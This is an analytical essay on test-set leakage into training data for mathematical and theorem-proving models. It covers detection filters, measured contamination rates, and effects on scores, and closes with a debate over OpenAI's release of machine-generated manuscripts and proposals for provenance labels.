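Word-overlap filters look for a run of consecutive words or symbols that two texts share. GPT-3's developers used a run of 13 words, which is longer than either of the English sentences above. Leang and colleagues use ten words for ordinary text and five tokens for Lean. If every symbol counts as a token, the phrase `(n : ℕ)` is a run of five, so the filter could flag thousands of unrelated theorems. It would still miss the generated theorem above, which shares no run of five with the test problem.

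Leang and colleagues also compare the structure of Lean statements while ignoring variable names. This would catch a version that only replaced *n* with *k*, but not one that also factored the polynomial. *daVinci-Prover* describes a stricter comparison that ignores only the theorem's name and its proof. Its filter automatically confirms a match only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, to avoid false alarms from generic statements. The test problem above is much shorter, so the filter would not automatically confirm a copy of it under a new name.

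Logical equivalence has the opposite problem, as it did with translations, because any two proved theorems imply each other. In `bridge`, a prover could ignore the assumption `h` and prove the conclusion directly, by treating even and odd *n* separately. A usable test might allow algebraic rearrangement and a few standard theorems such as `even_iff_two_dvd`, but forbid induction, case analysis and searches of the whole library. A library search could also let the prover ignore `h`, because Mathlib already contains the fact that *n*(*n* + 1) is even.

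The similarity threshold for counting two problems as duplicates is a matter of judgment. If it requires too close a match, rewritten test problems get through, and if it accepts too loose a match, easy theorems count as duplicates of unrelated ones.

### How much leakage researchers have found

Measured leakage rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. The daVinci-Prover team looked for nearly exact copies and found 29 among 2,137 test problems, or 1.4%. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *ProofEvolve*, used language models to check 1,000 test theorems from LeanWorkbook for near-duplicates of the 9,968 theorems their system had drawn on. They removed 256, leaving 744.

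In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used the broadest definition. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. For each programming problem, they collected the most similar training texts and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. A training text could therefore count as a match even if it posed a more general problem.

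| Training data | Test problems | Method of matching | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| daVinci-Prover corpus | Several benchmarks, 2,137 problems | Nearly exact copies | 1.4% |
| daVinci-Prover corpus | miniF2F, 244 problems | Nearly exact copies | 6.6% |
| MATH training set | MATH, 5,000 problems | Model judge | 1.6% |
| MathInstruct, a fine-tuning collection | MATH, 5,000 problems | Model judge | 15.4% |
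| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval, 164 problems | Model judge | 12.8% |
| ProofEvolve's source theorems | LeanWorkbook, 1,000 theorems | Model judges | 25.6% |
| Olmo 3 data | CodeForces programming contests | Model judge, broad definition | 75.9% |
| Olmo 3 data | MBPP, basic Python exercises | Model judge, broad definition | 100% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because any large collection of code will contain some of the programs MBPP asks for, such as one that flattens a nested list. The same is probably true of elementary theorems in a large Lean corpus. On CodeForces, easier problems were more likely to have a match. If theorems follow this pattern, much of the leakage will involve problems that a good prover could solve anyway.

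The Olmo figures are also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a single false match counts a problem as leaked. If a judge compares each problem with 100 unrelated texts and wrongly accepts 1% of them, about 63% of the problems will have at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the matches, which reduces this risk. They consider their figures lower bounds because the judge missed many real matches and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

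Standard filters removed few of these matching pairs. The best single method removed 6.5% for CodeForces. All the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

### How leakage changes scores

If a share *c* of the test problems has leaked, and a model solves a share *h* of the leaked problems but would otherwise have solved only a share *s* of them, its score is too high by:

```
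c × (h − s)
```

The daVinci-Prover team found that 6.6% of miniF2F had leaked. If a prover would have solved 80% of those problems without the leak and solves all of them with it, its score rises by 1.3 points, or about three problems. With the 25.6% from LeanWorkbook and a prover that would otherwise solve 40%, the increase could reach 15 points.

Rewording leaked test problems does little to stop a model from benefiting from them. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the test questions of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and trained Llama 2 on the reworded versions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. This is an extreme case because the training data consisted of the reworded test set.

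When the training data are secret, researchers can test the model instead. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, word for word and correctly answered 7.

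The table shows results when models saw the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a newer benchmark, in a version from May 2025.

| Model and benchmark | Rest of the question reproduced exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

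This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, because a general skill at guessing how mathematical questions continue would have helped on the newer benchmark too.

The leak also made a useless training method look effective. On MATH-500, the Qwen model improved even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the model's earlier training data. The model then improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the format of the prompts, and arithmetic differs from MATH in other ways. Training on a corpus of generated theorems could likewise look effective if it only makes a prover better at recalling test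 problems from its earlier training data.

Checking whether a model can complete partial test questions would probably miss most leakage through generated theorems. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model that trained on a reworded question will not complete the original wording.

Leaked test problems may also raise a model's accuracy on problems that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on variants of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, although the training data contained no variants of the other half. In a more realistic test, where variants made up 500 of 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than they did without the variants.

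These gains may come from practice with this type of puzzle, because the models without variants didn't train on any stories of this kind. A comparison with new stories unrelated to any test problem would have shown whether the leak itself mattered. Either way, a developer can't assume that removing the leaked problems from a test leaves a fair score on the rest.

The same team's other results show that contamination is hard to separate from usefulness. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something general about programming. Training on reworded logic puzzles brought almost no gain, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. None of these experiments used formal theorems, so the size of the effect in Lean is unknown.

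### What theorem projects do about leakage

Most projects remove the matches they can find. Alchemy did this and also tested on theorems that require unseen premises. Leang and colleagues also compare proofs with names and constants removed, to catch copies that differ only in those details.

Leang and colleagues made 488 altered versions of the miniF2F test problems. A prover that relies on memorized proofs should do worse on these than on the originals. But a lower score would be hard to interpret if the alterations also made the problems harder. A leak of an original problem is also a partial leak of its altered version, so the new set isn't completely free of contamination.

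Ye and colleagues have some of the best evidence that machine-generated proofs can help even after near-duplicates are removed. Their system kept a library of 5,546 proofs that it had found and Lean had accepted. On the 744 remaining test theorems, looking up relevant proofs in this library raised the success rate by about four percentage points, while looking up random ones did not raise it. The researchers did not train the model on the proofs, so the experiment shows that the proofs contained useful information, but not that they would be good training data.

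Writing a new benchmark avoids past leaks, but its problems can still leak later. For *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians wrote 341 new Lean statements based on 24 advanced textbooks and courses. The team chose material that Mathlib doesn't cover. The models are given the ordinary-language proof and have to formalize it, so they gain little from having memorized it.

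The models don't seem to have memorized Lean proofs of these problems either. Of 230 tasks with one missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could test its code in Lean and revise it, but only six when it had a single attempt and no tools. A model that had memorized complete proofs should have done much better without tools, unless the memorized code no longer worked in the current version of Lean. But the benchmark is public, so later training corpora may include it and any published solutions.

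Programs can also generate new test problems whenever a researcher needs them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used random arithmetic problems of this kind, and *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) proposes the same approach for theorems, with each problem in both Lean and ordinary language. Individual problems in a generated test are harder to leak, but the test covers only the kinds of problem its program can produce. If a developer trains a model on theorems from the same generator, the model will have trained on the same kinds of problem even if every test problem is new.

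### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the results fall into 372 groups, and the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company put the manuscripts on GitHub, along with Lean versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and rules for revising and citing the manuscripts.

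OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others depended on. The three manuscripts are 0.4% of the collection, but this is not an error rate, because one day was far too short for anyone to check the rest. The case also shows that a single mistake can lead to several faulty papers when a model builds new results on its own earlier ones.

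*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) puts the number of Lean-checked papers in the release at 162, or about 22%.

### The charge of pollution

The computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read a proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it in other work. In the 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's release industrial pollution of mathematics. Generating a proof now costs almost nothing, but reading one still takes an expert's time, so a flood of manuscripts makes it harder to find the valuable ones.

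They also object that formal statements can differ from the mathematics they are meant to express, and that checkers can fail. Even a correct proof, they argue, is of little use if nobody can learn a method from it. They challenge AI developers to choose one good theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions.

They overstate some of their claims. They write that OpenAI withdrew manuscripts quietly, but the company announced the withdrawal and gave the reason. They attribute the failure of nanoda, the independent checker, in the Collatz case to blind spots it shared with Lean, but an unrelated bug caused it. They also predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, which is hard to reconcile with this year's complete Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite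 simple groups.

Their main argument is about human readers, and it applies only partly to training data. They say that a verified proof conveys a single bit of information, that the theorem is true. A language model, however, trains on the whole text of the proof and does not have to choose which papers to read. Their complaint that machine proofs leave out motivation and failed attempts is more relevant, since including these might help a model learn how to find proofs. OpenAI published only ten summaries of its model's reasoning for 722 manuscripts.

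DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false lemma in a shared library could make any statement provable. This danger is real for a library and for a prover that uses it, but smaller for a pretraining corpus, because a model that reads one false lemma among millions of true ones does not start to accept every statement.

### The case for publishing checked results

OpenAI says it wants the results to enable further progress in mathematics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advise the company described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". On this view, publication lets other people begin the social process that DeMillo and Lipton consider essential, which can't happen while a result stays inside a company.

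History offers some support for this position. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recalls that the 1976 proof of the four color theorem relied on computer checks that no person could do by hand. It accepts the 1979 argument that mathematicians establish trust socially, but says the argument was wrong about where that social process would lead. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) notes that the number of certified theorems no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them, which makes it harder to decide which theorems answer questions that mathematicians have asked.

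For training data, the case for publishing a result is strongest when it has a checked proof and a clear label. A developer can then verify the proof again, decide how much weight to give the result, or leave it out. The developer can do none of this with an unchecked manuscript in ordinary prose if nothing in the text identifies it as machine-written. DeMillo and Lipton don't want to ban machine proofs either, and accept that a useful lemma from one could become part of mathematics after people have examined it.

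### How much machine-written mathematics is in circulation

Machines wrote at least 96% of the combined lines of Lean code in Mathlib and the three large libraries that AI agents produced in 2026. This figure does not cover the many smaller public Lean projects, but a developer who collects Lean code without filtering by origin will now get mostly machine-written text.

The 722 manuscripts would add little to the ordinary mathematical prose used for training. If they average 30 pages, at 700 tokens per page, they total about 15 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of Nemotron-CC-Math. It would take almost 90 releases of this size to reach 1%. Developers deliberately add far more synthetic text than that, as in the Limite 1B corpus.

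None of the studies discussed here measures how much of the mathematics in preprints or on the web is machine-written without a label, how much of it is false, or how it affects models trained on it. The experiments on model collapse give only indirect evidence about that effect. Arnal and colleagues warn of a growing body of plausible but incorrect results that will become harder to audit. This is a prediction, but a reasonable one, since models now produce long proofs faster than experts can read them.

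### Provenance labels

The idea of labeling uncertain mathematics is older than language models. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that mathematicians clearly separate speculative results from rigorous ones. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, William Thurston replied that mathematicians produce human understanding and that formal checking is not the main source of their reliability, while Michael Atiyah disliked the proposal's authoritarian tone. Their dispute was about rigor, but a label for machine-generated theorems also has to record where a theorem came from.

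Some mathematicians now want authors to disclose their use of AI, which Scientific American reports is one of the main recommendations of a declaration that grew out of a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers in Leiden. The declaration also calls for peer review of all papers. Disclosure would help readers, but a training pipeline needs details that a program can read.

The most useful detail is the seed. If the label on "2 divides *k*(*k* + 1)" listed "*n*² + *n* is even" as its seed, a filter could remove the theorem without comparing the two statements. The daVinci-Prover team already counts an exact link to a test problem's source as a confirmed match. Recording the seed doesn't help when a generator has memorized the test problem or produced an equivalent by chance, because no one knows of a link to record.

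A label should also identify the generator, the version of the proof checker and any person who compared the formal statement with the original. If someone finds a flaw in the checker, developers can identify the affected proofs and recheck them. Recording the generator would also let developers keep human-written mathematics in the training mix, which protected models from steep decline in the experiments with repeated rounds.

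Labels are easy to lose when people copy text between sites, and corrections may never reach the copies. A crawler that copied OpenAI's repository on October 6 would have collected the three faulty manuscripts without any notice of their withdrawal. A label therefore also needs a version date and a permanent link to later corrections, and developers would have to follow that link before each training run.
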